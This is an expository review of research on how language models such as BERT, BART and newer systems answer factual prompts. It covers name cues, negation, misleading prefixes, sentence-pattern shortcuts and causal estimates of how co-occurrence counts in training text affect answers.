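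The result shows that a good score on LAMA is poor evidence that a model has used the relation between subject and object. Once the type of answer is fixed, a loose association between the two is enough to get about as many answers right as BERT does.

### False nationalities in summaries

Guessing from a name can be reasonable when a model has no better evidence. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) studied a task where the prompt contains better evidence. They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, which state the person's nationality, and replaced the person's name with one from another country. They then had models summarize the text and counted how often the summary gave the nationality associated with the new name.

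In one biography, researchers replaced the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard with Naoki Tsukahara, then summarized the text with a BART model fine-tuned on short news summaries. The biography still called him a former athlete from France and a French champion, but the summary said he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother. The model made this kind of error in 27 percent of summaries when the new name was Asian, 13 percent when it was European, 4 percent when it was African and 3 percent when it was American. Because the researchers changed only the name, this is stronger evidence that the model used the name as a cue than any score on LAMA.

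Tsukahara is a real athlete, so BART might have recalled facts about him instead of inferring his nationality from his name. The team tested this by inserting names that didn't come from Wikipedia. The error rate was still 26 percent for Chinese names and 32 percent for Vietnamese ones, compared with 4 percent for German and 2 percent for French. The errors also matched associations BART had before it was trained to summarize. Given the prompt "[name] is a citizen of", it chose the expected country for 71 percent of Asian names but only 14 percent of American ones. Across countries, the correlation between this accuracy and the rate of false nationalities was about 0.8.

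Ladhak and colleagues don't settle why Asian names have the strongest effect. One possible reason is that some languages, such as Japanese and Korean, are spoken mostly in one country. The spelling of some names may also be easier to recognize, or stereotypes in the training text may contribute. Even so, a name can be a poor guide to nationality. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) reports that "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries. BART described Jung Lee as one of South Korea's best-known writers, although the text it was given described Lee as a French writer born in Paris.

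How often a name cue overrides a stated fact depends heavily on the model and its training. PEGASUS, which copies longer stretches of the original, gave false nationalities for 5 percent of Asian names. Training only small added modules instead of all of BART cut its overall error rate from 12.9 to 6.7 percent, though the pattern across countries stayed the same. In *AdvSumm*, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) later measured 5.6 percent for their own version of BART and 0.8 percent for Flan-T5, a 2022 model trained on a wide range of instructions.

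*NameBERT* (2026) examined a more recent model, GPT-4o, on 1,041 SimpleQA questions that ask for a person's name. GPT-4o got 33.6 percent right. The mix of nationalities was similar among its wrong names and the correct ones, so it wasn't simply substituting English names when it failed. This fits the idea that false completions stay on topic, but a similar overall mix doesn't show that each wrong name had the right nationality.

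### Removing the facts from the training text

None of these tests establish what the model had read in training. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Romina Oji and colleagues at Linköping University controlled part of the training data. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English to limit forgetting. They deleted chosen facts from the Persian text to test whether the model would carry over what it had learned in English.

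The SIFT test set has 500 triples covering 20 relations. The subjects of 114 triples are from Iran or the wider Persian-speaking world, and those of the other 386 are known around the world. For each triple, the model chooses among five answers. Scoring works as in BEAR, but is adjusted for length and averaged over five templates.

Each triple comes with two sets of wrong answers. The random set contains other objects of the same relation. The close set contains deliberately tempting answers, such as a country's largest city when the question is about its capital, or other Iranian cities when it is about an Iranian's birthplace. An Iranian-sounding name helps when only one of the five cities is in Iran, but helps little when all five are.

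| Persian training text | Share removed | Persian accuracy, random distractors | Persian accuracy, close distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model only) | – | 31.4 | 26.0 |
| Full text | 0 | 61.6 | 46.6 |
| Without sentences containing subject and object | 0.61% | 54.2 | 40.0 |
| Without sentences containing the subject | 8.50% | 42.4 | 32.4 |
| Subject sentences replaced with neutral ones | 8.09% | 35.2 | 28.0 |
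| Random other sentences removed | 7.79% | 61.4 | 47.2 |

Random guessing would score 20 percent. The English model scored somewhat higher in Persian without any Persian training, so its scores are a more realistic baseline.

Close distractors lowered accuracy in every condition. For the model that never saw the subjects in Persian, accuracy fell by 10 points in Persian and by 15.8 points in English (from 67.4 to 51.6 percent). Oji and colleagues attribute this to surface cues that stop working when the options are alike. But partial knowledge would have a similar effect. A model that had learned only that Einstein died in the United States could pick Princeton if the other options were foreign cities, but would have to guess if they were American.

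Removing the sentences that contain both subject and object, in order to delete facts from the training text, lowered Persian accuracy with close distractors only from 46.6 to 40.0 percent. Removing every sentence that names the subject lowered it to 32.4 percent. The team's explanation is that facts often span several sentences. For example, a page might read "Einstein moved to America in 1933. He spent the rest of his life in Princeton." Neither sentence contains both "Einstein" and "Princeton", so both stay in the training text, and a model that reads them together can still learn the link. In support of this, the model still correctly answered in Persian 30.1 percent of the facts it had missed in English, and these are unlikely to have transferred from English. After the removal of all subject sentences, that figure was 24.4 percent, about the same as for the English model.

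The amount of text deleted can't explain the difference, because removing a similar amount of unrelated text did no harm. But deleting every mention of a subject also prevents the model from learning the Persian spelling of the subject's name, which could make a fact learned in English harder to retrieve. The neutral sentences were meant to test this by restoring the names without the facts. Accuracy fell further when these sentences were statements but rose when they were questions, so the role of unfamiliar names remains unclear.

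Close distractors appeared to have the largest effect on Persian-related facts. Of those the model got right in English, it also got 55.2 percent right in Persian with random distractors, but only 25.0 percent with close ones. For general facts, the figures were 48.7 and 41.5 percent. The model thus did better on Persian-related facts than on general facts when the distractors were random, but worse when they were close, as one would expect if it had been using Persian names to pick out the answers.

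The size of that drop is much less certain than its direction. The team used the same type of distractor in both languages, so the two percentages cover different sets of facts. With close distractors, the model got 21.1 percent of the 114 Persian-related facts right in English, about what guessing would achieve. The 25.0 percent therefore amounts to 6 of 24 facts, many of which the model may never have known. It had seen little English text about these subjects, which appeared a median of 284 times, compared with 196,000 for the general subjects.

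### Designing tests around the cues

Given these results, test designers can hide the subject to see how well a model does from the template alone, and they can spread the correct answers evenly so that guessing a common answer scores poorly. For multiple-choice tests, they can choose distractors that fit the subject's name and region as well as the correct answer does. They can also run a nearest-neighbor search, which takes little compute, to check whether answering the questions requires using the relation.

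The main reply to the critics is that a model that beats such baselines has presumably learned something more. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, provide some of the best evidence for this. They trained a simple classifier on other Wikidata facts and gave it only the words in the subject's name. It got 24.6 percent of LAMA right, partly by learning that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. They also trained versions of BERT that had lost some or all of their pretraining, and set aside every fact that any of these controls could predict. On the remaining 23,493 facts, the ordinary pretrained BERT-base still scored 24.3 percent with LAMA's own templates.

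However, a baseline accounts only for the cues it can learn. The controls had at most 1,000 example facts per relation, whereas BERT was trained on billions of words and could have learned associations with much rarer names. Zhong and colleagues accept that they can't rule out other ways to guess the remaining facts, or tell which strategy produced a particular answer. The reply is most convincing for relations such as "capital of", where BERT-base scored about 74 percent with or without the helpful names.

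Even there, a bare association like the one between Ottawa and Canada could produce the right answer, unless the test also asks about another relation with the same type of answer.

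## Negation, distracting words and sentence patterns

Adding "not" to a prompt tests whether a model uses the whole sentence, because a model that has only linked "Ottawa" with "Canada" gives the same answer with or without "not". Adding an irrelevant word before the prompt tests whether the model keeps its answer when the true answer hasn't changed.

### "Birds can" and "Birds cannot"

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2020) added "not" or a similar word to LAMA's prompts, which gave them 42,867 pairs of original and negated prompts. They compared each model's predictions for the two versions using rank correlation and overlap. Rank correlation measures how similarly the model ordered the possible answers, with 1 meaning the same order. Overlap is the share of pairs with the same top answer.

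BERT-large's top completion for both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." was "fly", followed by "sing" and "talk" in the first case and "sing" and "speak" in the second. The negation raised the probability of "fly" from about 61 to 74 percent.

| Prompts | BERT-large, rank correlation | BERT-large, same top answer | ELMo, rank correlation | ELMo, same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet (such as "Birds can") | 0.89 | 31.3% | 0.97 | 63.5% |
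| T-REx, one object per subject and one subject per object (1-1) | 0.47 | 22.7% | 0.95 | 28.6% |
| T-REx, many subjects share an object (N-1) | 0.85 | 45.0% | 0.96 | 78.6% |
| T-REx, many-to-many (N-M) | 0.89 | 54.2% | 0.96 | 71.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.87 | 41.9% | 0.97 | 62.0% |

A high rank correlation is partly expected, since sentences with and without "not" usually call for the same type of word. Kassner and Schütze therefore also tested changing the subject instead of adding "not", for example by asking about Newton's birthplace rather than Einstein's. This usually changed the rankings more than adding "not" did. They conclude that the models mostly rely on the co-occurrence of subject and answer and ignore negation.

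BERT-large changed its top answer in more than half of the pairs in most groups, so saying that it ignores negation is too strong. For example, it completed "Lexus is not owned by ..." with "Ferrari", which is true. A repeated answer can also be correct, because the overlap includes pairs where BERT got the original prompt wrong. If a model wrongly completes "Conti was born in ..." with "Rome", the same answer makes "Conti was not born in ..." true.

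Allyson Ettinger reached a similar conclusion in *What BERT Is Not* (2020), which tested BERT with diagnostics based on psycholinguistics. BERT's predictions barely changed between pairs such as "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...". These negation tests were much smaller, with sets of 72 and 16 sentences.

### Are negated prompts a fair test?

People rarely write sentences like "A robin is not a ...", and almost any noun would make this one true. Another difficulty, described in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2024), is that a model may process the "not" correctly but still answer "bird" because its stored knowledge about robins outweighs the negation.

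In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) avoided both problems by adding a sentence that rules out one particular answer, such as "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ...". Their results were much more favorable to the models. But when Kletz and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, small changes in wording had a large effect. BERT-large repeated the excluded verb in 3.3 percent of cases when the second sentence began "She likes to", and in 96.3 percent when it began "She really does like to". Even the 3.3 percent is weak evidence of understanding, because BERT-large repeated the verb in only 24.6 percent of cases when repeating it was acceptable.

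Their improved test starts from sentences such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ..." and keeps only those where the model answers "smoke". They then negate one of the two sentences, so that "smoke" is no longer a correct answer. As a control, they add "very" instead, which should not change the answer. The table shows how often each model stopped repeating the verb.

| Change | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
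|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doesn't like to smoke" | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| "isn't happy to" | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| "very happy to" (control) | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

BERT-base reacted more to "very" than to "not", so unnatural prompts and stored facts can't fully explain its failure. RoBERTa-large, a similar 2019 model trained on more text, did much better but still gave the excluded answer in 17 to 35 percent of cases. When both sentences were negative, it also stopped repeating the verb in 43.5 percent of cases, although "smoke" is a natural answer there. Some of its apparent success may therefore be a general reaction to negative words.

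### Training objective or capacity

Kassner and Schütze suspected that models handle negation badly because negative sentences are rare in training text. To test what BERT could learn without this imbalance, they trained BERT-base from scratch on an artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The text described 200 invented subjects with 10 pairs of opposite adjectives, in sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". Subjects in the same group had the same properties.

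For 70 percent of the subjects, the text included both the positive and the negative sentences. For the others it included only one kind, and the model had to infer the rest. If the text included "x is good", for example, the model should have been able to complete "x is not ..." with "bad". BERT scored 0.9 on sentences it had seen but 0.2 on those it had to infer. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT with labeled examples to classify sentences as true or false, and it scored 1.0 on unseen sentences.

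The perfect score shows that a network of this size and design can represent the distinction, so BERT more likely failed because filling gaps in this text provided too little training signal for the rule. However, the two scores come from different tasks, and choosing between "true" and "false" is easier than finding the right adjective. BERT also scored 0.2 on the positive sentences it had to infer, so it may have had trouble with inference in general as well as with the word "not".

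Gap-filling may still be able to teach negation, since RoBERTa-large was also trained that way and passed most of the test by Kletz and colleagues. More targeted training can also help. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), additional pretraining on tasks about negation improved BERT's results on negated sentence pairs by 5.1 to 25.5 percent in one test of whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa improved less.

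### Negation in current models

At first, larger models were no better at handling negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2023 study of GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT in which sensitivity to negation did not improve or got worse as models grew, and only instruction tuning helped.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Each prompt came with two possible answers, one correct for the positive version and one for the negative, so each version had only one right answer. The models chose correctly for 92 to 97 percent of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58 percent of the negative ones. A typical error was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

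Yet in 95 to 98 percent of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the model's preference toward the right answer. Suppose a model favors "bird" by 100 to 1 after "can fly" and by 3 to 1 after "cannot fly". The negation has a large effect, but the model still answers "bird". When the researchers blocked information from earlier words in some of the later layers, accuracy on negative prompts rose to between 64 and 69 percent. These models thus process negation better than their answers suggest, but associations like the one between flying and birds often outweigh it.

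The problem persists in newer commercial models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) added "not", "never" and similar expressions to questions from six datasets. It included only questions that a model had originally answered correctly, and counted a failure only if the model gave the same answer to the negated version. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", any answer other than Madrid passes. On average, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52.0 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 39.7 percent. On PopQA, a dataset of simple factual questions, the rates were 44.7 and 33.7 percent. When the two models did change their answer, the new one was of the right type about 95 percent of the time.

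Larger models now seem to do better. In the Gemma 3 family, the average repetition rate fell from 61 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model to 37 percent for the 27-billion-parameter model. It's unclear how much models have improved since BERT, because Kassner and Schütze also counted prompts that BERT had originally answered wrongly.

The test's wording is still a problem, because Yoon and colleagues required the questions to be grammatical but not to sound natural. A person who reads "What is not the capital of Spain?" may suspect a typing error and answer "Madrid", and an assistant trained to work out what users want could do the same. This reading of the question as an error could also explain why the open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues attribute that pattern to a suppression mechanism too weak to overcome strong answers.

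But one of the datasets uses unfinished sentences such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", where a typing error is a less obvious explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 56.4 percent of those cases, more often than it did for PopQA questions, so misread intentions probably don't account for the whole failure. Further training can reduce the failure. After training on negated PopQA questions, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 changed its answer in 85.0 percent of cases on the other five datasets, up from 46.9 percent.

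### A misleading word before the prompt

Kassner and Schütze also tested whether irrelevant words could mislead BERT-large. In psychology, priming means that one stimulus influences the response to the next. Someone who has just seen the word "dog" may be more likely to say "wolf" when asked to name an animal. The researchers placed wrong answers, which they called "misprimes", before the text to be completed. Given "Talk? Birds can ...", BERT-large answered "talk".

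They made four versions, using only prompts that BERT-large had answered correctly. Its accuracy therefore started at 100 percent, and the table shows how many points it fell.

| Version | Added text | Example before "Munich is located in ..." | Drop, T-REx N-1 | Drop, T-REx 1-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A random word | "Dinosaurs?" | 22.1 | 12.7 |
| B | The right answer to another prompt about the same relation | "Somalia?" | 48.3 | 20.6 |
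| C | A wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly | "Prussia?" | 59.9 | 30.1 |
| D | As in C, followed by 20 short neutral sentences | "Prussia?", then sentences such as "Good to know." | 41.2 | 28.1 |

A random word used as a misprime lowered accuracy somewhat, but a plausible wrong answer lowered it far more, even from 20 sentences away. The effect was stronger in Google-RE, where version C made BERT-large lose 99.5 percent of its correct answers about birthplaces. Without a misprime, the model gave Moscow a probability of about 30 percent as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine. With "Kiev?" in front of the prompt, Moscow fell to about 0.2 percent and Kiev rose to nearly 100 percent.

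Kassner and Schütze think this suggests that BERT matches the prompt to similar text instead of recalling facts. But if a page mentions Kiev and then says where someone was born, Kiev does become a more likely answer. As with name cues, relying on such a clue is a defect only when it overrides better evidence, and BERT's 30 percent for Moscow suggests that it had little confidence in the birthplace to begin with. Its accuracy fell least on one-to-one relations such as capitals, where it started much higher.

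In a more natural example from the same researchers, BERT completed "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of ..." with "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem". Tancred did take part in the siege of Antioch, so this completion isn't clearly false.

### Irrelevant text in later models

Single words still affect later models, but they seem less likely to displace a well-known fact. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models by putting a random word or an unrelated sentence before the prompt. Whatever the added text, its words became more likely answers, often by a factor of 10 to 100. But most had started with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1 percent, so even a large increase often left them unlikely.

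For capitals, the distracting answer rose from an average rank of about 1,757 to 38 in Llama 3.1 8B, but the correct answer stayed in first place on average. The correct answer was still typically about 2,000 times as probable as the distracting one, whereas for the color of the inside of a fruit it was less than three times as probable.

The added text can also help by making the intended question clearer. Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but with "Spanish" when the prompt followed a sentence stating that the primary language in Russia is Russian.

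*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were better than smaller ones at resisting false statements but worse at ignoring random words. It compared seven Cerebras-GPT models from 2023, measuring how much the added text raised a wrong answer's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. A false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" raised it by 9.69 in the smallest model, with 111 million parameters, but by only 2.30 in the largest, with 13 billion. With a random word, the increase grew from 0.82 to 1.97. The Pythia models showed the same pattern, but both families are far behind current systems.

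Longer irrelevant text remains a serious problem. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, adding documents without the answer lowered the model's scores on factual questions by 30 to 40 percent. Training it on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10 percent. The initial drop may have been so large partly because the prompt began with four example questions whose documents did contain the answers, which made it reasonable to expect the next answer to be in the documents too.

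Models that reason before answering are also vulnerable to distracting text, especially text that resembles the question. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo et al., 2026) added distracting text to 11 varied benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell by 9.0 percent with random documents and by 38.3 percent with misleading text written for each question. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several documents, it scored 87.3 with no added text, 85.0 with random documents and 37.4 with the misleading text. BERT's performance also fell much more with plausible wrong answers than with random words. This test is harsher than a misprime, because models are meant to rely on the documents in MuSiQue, and a convincing misleading document can be hard to tell from the rest.

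### Answering from the sentence pattern

Models can learn from the grammar of a prompt as well as its individual words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether models link grammatical patterns to subject areas. Zewe's MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* gives an example from the study. If many questions about countries have the same structure as "Where is Paris located?", a model may answer "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

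The team took facts about places, people, organizations and creative works from T-REx. They gave each relation its own sequence of parts of speech, then fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 sentences that followed these patterns. For countries, one sentence read "[subject] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [object]." They then tested the models with the pattern from training and with a pattern from another area, such as the one for genres. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, and tried paraphrases with a different structure.

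| Wording | 1B, usual pattern | 1B, pattern from another area | 13B, usual pattern | 13B, pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

The scores are for the instruction-tuned versions with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters. Antonyms made almost no difference to accuracy as long as the sentence pattern stayed the same, but a pattern from another area cut it by more than half. Shaib and colleagues conclude that grammar can override meaning, and that this also happens in larger models.

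The experiment's design makes this conclusion less certain. The team deliberately wrote sentences that say only that the subject and object are connected. During training, the sentence pattern was the main clue in the wording to whether the answer should be a country or a genre, so it was sensible for the models to use it. When a prompt combines the genre pattern with a subject whose expected answer is a country, nothing in the wording calls for a country, so the expected answer isn't the only reasonable one. The experiment shows that models can learn the type of answer from grammar, but not that they would follow the grammar if the sentence clearly stated a different relation.

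The results for random words also suggest that "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is an unusual case. When random words followed the usual pattern, the models gave the expected answer only 13 to 24 percent of the time, slightly less often than with a pattern from another area, so grammar alone was evidently not enough. When a model answers "France" to a nonsensical question about Paris, the association between the two names may be enough to produce that answer.

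## Do co-occurrence counts cause the answers?

Suppose a model names Toronto as Canada's capital, and its training text mentions Canada with Toronto more often than with Ottawa. The counts may well have caused the answer, but proving it requires showing that the answer would change if the counts changed. A match between counts and answers is not enough, because facts influence both. For example, people write about Paris and France together partly because Paris is the capital. A model that has learned this fact from their sentences gives the same answer as a model that only picks the word that appears most often with "Paris".

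The direct way to test whether co-occurrence counts cause a model's answers is to change the counts in the training text, retrain the model and ask it the same questions again. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) considered this impractical for large models. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, the team, which included several of ParaRel's researchers, instead estimated the effect from already trained models and their training text.

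### Three hypotheses and a causal graph

The team tested three ways in which training text could produce an answer without the model using the full fact.

- **Exact match:** the model has memorized a sentence and repeats the object that appeared in it. It would probably fail if someone reworded the sentence.
- **Pattern-object co-occurrence:** the model picks the object that appears most often with the wording of the prompt, whoever the subject is. This is one possible source of prompt bias.
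- **Subject-object co-occurrence:** the model picks the object that appears most often with the subject, whatever the relation. If Chicago appears with Barack Obama more than any other city does, the model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago".

A model could use different shortcuts for different prompts, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

The team then drew a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. Facts about the world affect which subjects and objects people mention together. Facts, wordings and these co-occurrences shape the sentences people write, which make up the training text. The text shapes the model, and the model and the prompt together produce the answer. Leaving out an arrow also means assuming that one variable has no direct influence on another. Elazar and colleagues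 chose the arrows through several rounds of discussion, so their results depend on that judgment.

### Back-door adjustment

A confounder is a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. It opens what statisticians call a back door between the two, because they can then vary together even if neither affects the other. If researchers can measure the confounder $Z$, they can estimate the effect of $X$ on $Y$ without an experiment:

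$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

The expression $do(X)$ means that someone sets $X$ to a value instead of observing it. The formula weights the rate of $Y$ at each level of the confounder by how common that level is among all cases.

An invented example shows the difference this makes. Each case pairs a person with a city. The city is the one that appears most often with the person in the training text in 1,000 treated cases, and some other city in 1,000 control cases. The outcome $Y$ is whether the model gives the city as the person's birthplace. The confounder is whether the two names appear together rarely (low counts) or often (high counts).

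| | Treated cases | Model gives the city | Control cases | Model gives the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low counts | 300 | 60 (20%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| High counts | 700 | 350 (50%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 410 (41%) | 1,000 | 110 (11%) |

The raw difference is 30 percentage points. But 70 percent of the treated cases have high counts, compared with 10 percent of the control cases, and high counts make the answer more likely in both groups. Low counts make up 60 percent of all 2,000 cases, so the adjusted rates are

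$$\text{treated: } 0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.32 \qquad \text{control: } 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.14$$

The adjusted difference is 18 points. This is the average treatment effect, the difference in how often an outcome occurs with and without a supposed cause, after adjusting for other factors. The other 12 points came from the uneven mix of counts. The 18 points are a causal effect only if there are no other confounders.

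### Matched controls and anti-patterns

Elazar and colleagues applied this method to facts from LAMA and wordings from ParaRel. They counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same sentence in BERT's training text, which consisted of English Wikipedia and a collection of books. For each treated case, they chose a control that was as similar as possible.

| Hypothesis | Treated case | Matched control | Adjusted for |
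|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The completed sentence is in the training text | The same fact in a wording that is not in the text | Wording, fact and subject-object count |
| Pattern-object | The object is the most common one with this wording | The same subject and wording with the next most common object | Whether the completed sentence is in the text |
| Subject-object | The object is the most common one with this subject | The same subject and wording with the next most common object | Subject-object count, in five bands |

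Ordinary prompts are a poor test of the subject-object hypothesis because the object that most often co-occurs with the subject is often the correct answer. The team therefore wrote 194 anti-patterns for 35 relations. An anti-pattern keeps the type of answer but changes the relation, so the original answer is probably wrong. For example, "X worked for Y" became "X acquired Y", and "X is located in Y" became "X is located in Y's twin city". A model that ignores the relation would still give the original object.

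In one example, "Safari" appears with "Apple" in 269 sentences and with "Google" in 256, so Apple is the treated object and Google the control. The model completed "Safari is a product of" with "Apple". It completed the anti-pattern "Safari was sold to" with "Boeing", which is false but is not Apple, the object with the higher count. However, it completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

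### Effects in masked models

The team tested 32 masked models: the two sizes of BERT, 25 copies of BERT-base that started from different random settings, four sizes of ALBERT (a BERT-like model with fewer parameters) and a version of RoBERTa. The team retrained RoBERTa on BERT's training text because the original RoBERTa's isn't public. The table gives average treatment effects in percentage points.

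| Model | Exact match | Pattern-object | Subject-object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 copies of BERT-base (average) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT, four sizes (range) | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |
| Control: always follows the heuristic | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Control: always gives the correct object | 1.62 | 0 | 0.23 |
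| Control: BERT-base with random weights | −0.45 | −2.88 | 0.29 |

In BERT and ALBERT, the subject-object effect is the largest, and the controls suggest that it is not just an artifact of the method. Untrained models with random weights scored between about −0.1 and 0.5 on this measure. The pattern-object estimates are noisier. Untrained ALBERT models scored between −2.58 and 3.58, so the 3.10 for the smallest trained ALBERT could be noise. The exact-match effects in the table are small, but all of them exceed the 1.62 that a model would score if it always answered correctly.

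Elazar and colleagues interpret the average effect of 18.54 to mean that 18.54 percent of BERT-base's predictions are based on the object that appears most often with the subject. An average effect can't support that interpretation, because it compares how often the model chose the most frequent object with how often it chose the second most frequent one, and doesn't identify the reason for any single answer.

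RoBERTa differs sharply from BERT, although both were trained on the same text. The team suggests that this may be because BERT and ALBERT were also trained on a task about pairs of sentences, while RoBERTa wasn't. They didn't test this explanation, and they trained only one RoBERTa. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the subject-object effect varied little among the 25 copies of BERT (standard deviation 0.58).

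The team also measured the retrained RoBERTa after each of its 83 passes through the text. The co-occurrence effects leveled off after about 20 passes. The exact-match effect stayed near zero for the first 30 passes and then rose slowly to 5.39, as expected if the model was gradually memorizing sentences.

### Large differences between relations

The effects behind these averages range from nothing to more than 50 points across relations. The next table shows the three weakest and three strongest relations for each hypothesis, averaged over the 25 copies of BERT-base.

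| Hypothesis | Weakest effects | Strongest effects |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Continent −0.57, developer −0.22, original language of a show 0.00 | Religion 42.00, genre 30.89, member of 20.46 |
| Pattern-object | Part of 0.00, citizenship 0.02, field of work 0.28 | Member of 50.34, genre 50.31, original language of a show 27.01 |
| Subject-object | Occupation 0.01, place of birth 1.93, field of work 1.96 | Manufacturer 57.73, capital of 57.64, continent 50.78 |

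The study's example is Barack Obama's birthplace, but place of birth has one of the weakest subject-object effects. These estimates give little reason to think that BERT gives false birthplaces mainly because of how many sentences mention a person and a city together.

The effect is strongest for manufacturers, but it may come partly from product names that contain the answer. Any sentence about the Fiat Multipla also contains the word "Fiat", so a model would give the same answer whether it copied from the name or relied on co-occurrence counts. A control with the same subject doesn't separate these explanations, because the name favors Fiat over every other manufacturer.

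Capitals are among the facts that BERT recalls most accurately, and they also have one of the largest subject-object effects. If BERT has learned that Paris is the capital of France but handles "not" badly, it will complete "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". The method attributes this answer to co-occurrence, although a stored fact could have produced it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that a small effect may mean that the model failed to retain the facts. By the same reasoning, a large effect may partly reflect facts that it did retain.

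### Limits of the estimates

The method assumes that the researchers have observed every variable that affects both the counts and the answers, which Elazar and colleagues call a strong and untestable assumption. Name cues are one plausible hidden confounder. Statisticians can calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to overturn a result, but the team left that to later work.

The adjustment for counts is also coarse. "Paris" appears with "France" in 31,535 sentences and with "Germany" in 3,042, but both pairs fall into the highest of the five bands, which covers everything above 1,000. A treated object can therefore have ten times the count of its control within the same band. For Safari, the treated object leads the control by only 13 sentences. It seems unlikely that removing 14 sentences about Apple would make BERT switch to Google, so in such cases being the most frequent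 companion is probably a proxy for something else.

The published examples are also inconsistent about what counts as following the heuristic. "Apple" counts when it correctly completes "Safari is a product of", but "France" doesn't count when it correctly completes "Paris, the capital of". The control that always answers correctly scored near zero, which suggests that the inconsistency made little difference.

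Finally, the models could choose only among objects that occur with the relation in the database, so the effects might be different with a free choice of words. All the models tested were also masked models, so the results are not direct evidence about the next-word models behind today's assistants.

### Words that matter within a sentence

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, estimated the treatment effect of words in the input. They took nearly 4.8 million test items from Wikipedia sentences, hid the object of a fact in each, and had masked language models fill the gap. They then also hid some of the other words and measured how far the correct answer fell in the model's ranking.

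The team compared three groups of words. Knowledge-dependent words name the subject and the relation, which together have only one answer in the database. Positionally close words are the ones nearest the gap. Highly co-occurring words have the strongest statistical link to the answer across Wikipedia. As a control, the team hid the same number of words at random. For example, one sentence states that Columbus was born in 1451, "died 20 May 1506" and was an Italian explorer, and the model has to fill in the date of death.

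| Words hidden | Example | Dependence score | Accuracy afterwards | Correlation with success on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36% | – |
| Knowledge-dependent | "Columbus", "died" | 0.159 | 22% | 0.15 |
| Positionally close | "died", "was" | 0.409 | 3% | −0.22 |
| Highly co-occurring | "Columbus", "explorer" | 0.178 | 20% | 0.00 |
| Random | – | 0.108 | 27% | −0.08 |

The dependence score is the average drop in reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct answer comes first, 0.5 when it comes second, and 0 when it falls outside the top 100. The smaller BERT depended most on nearby words, but the more it depended on them for a fact, the worse it tended to do when asked for that fact with a short prompt. It tended to do better when it depended more on the subject and relation. In one sentence about the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, SpanBERT-large, a related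 model, depended almost entirely on the words expressing the fact and answered all three short prompts correctly.

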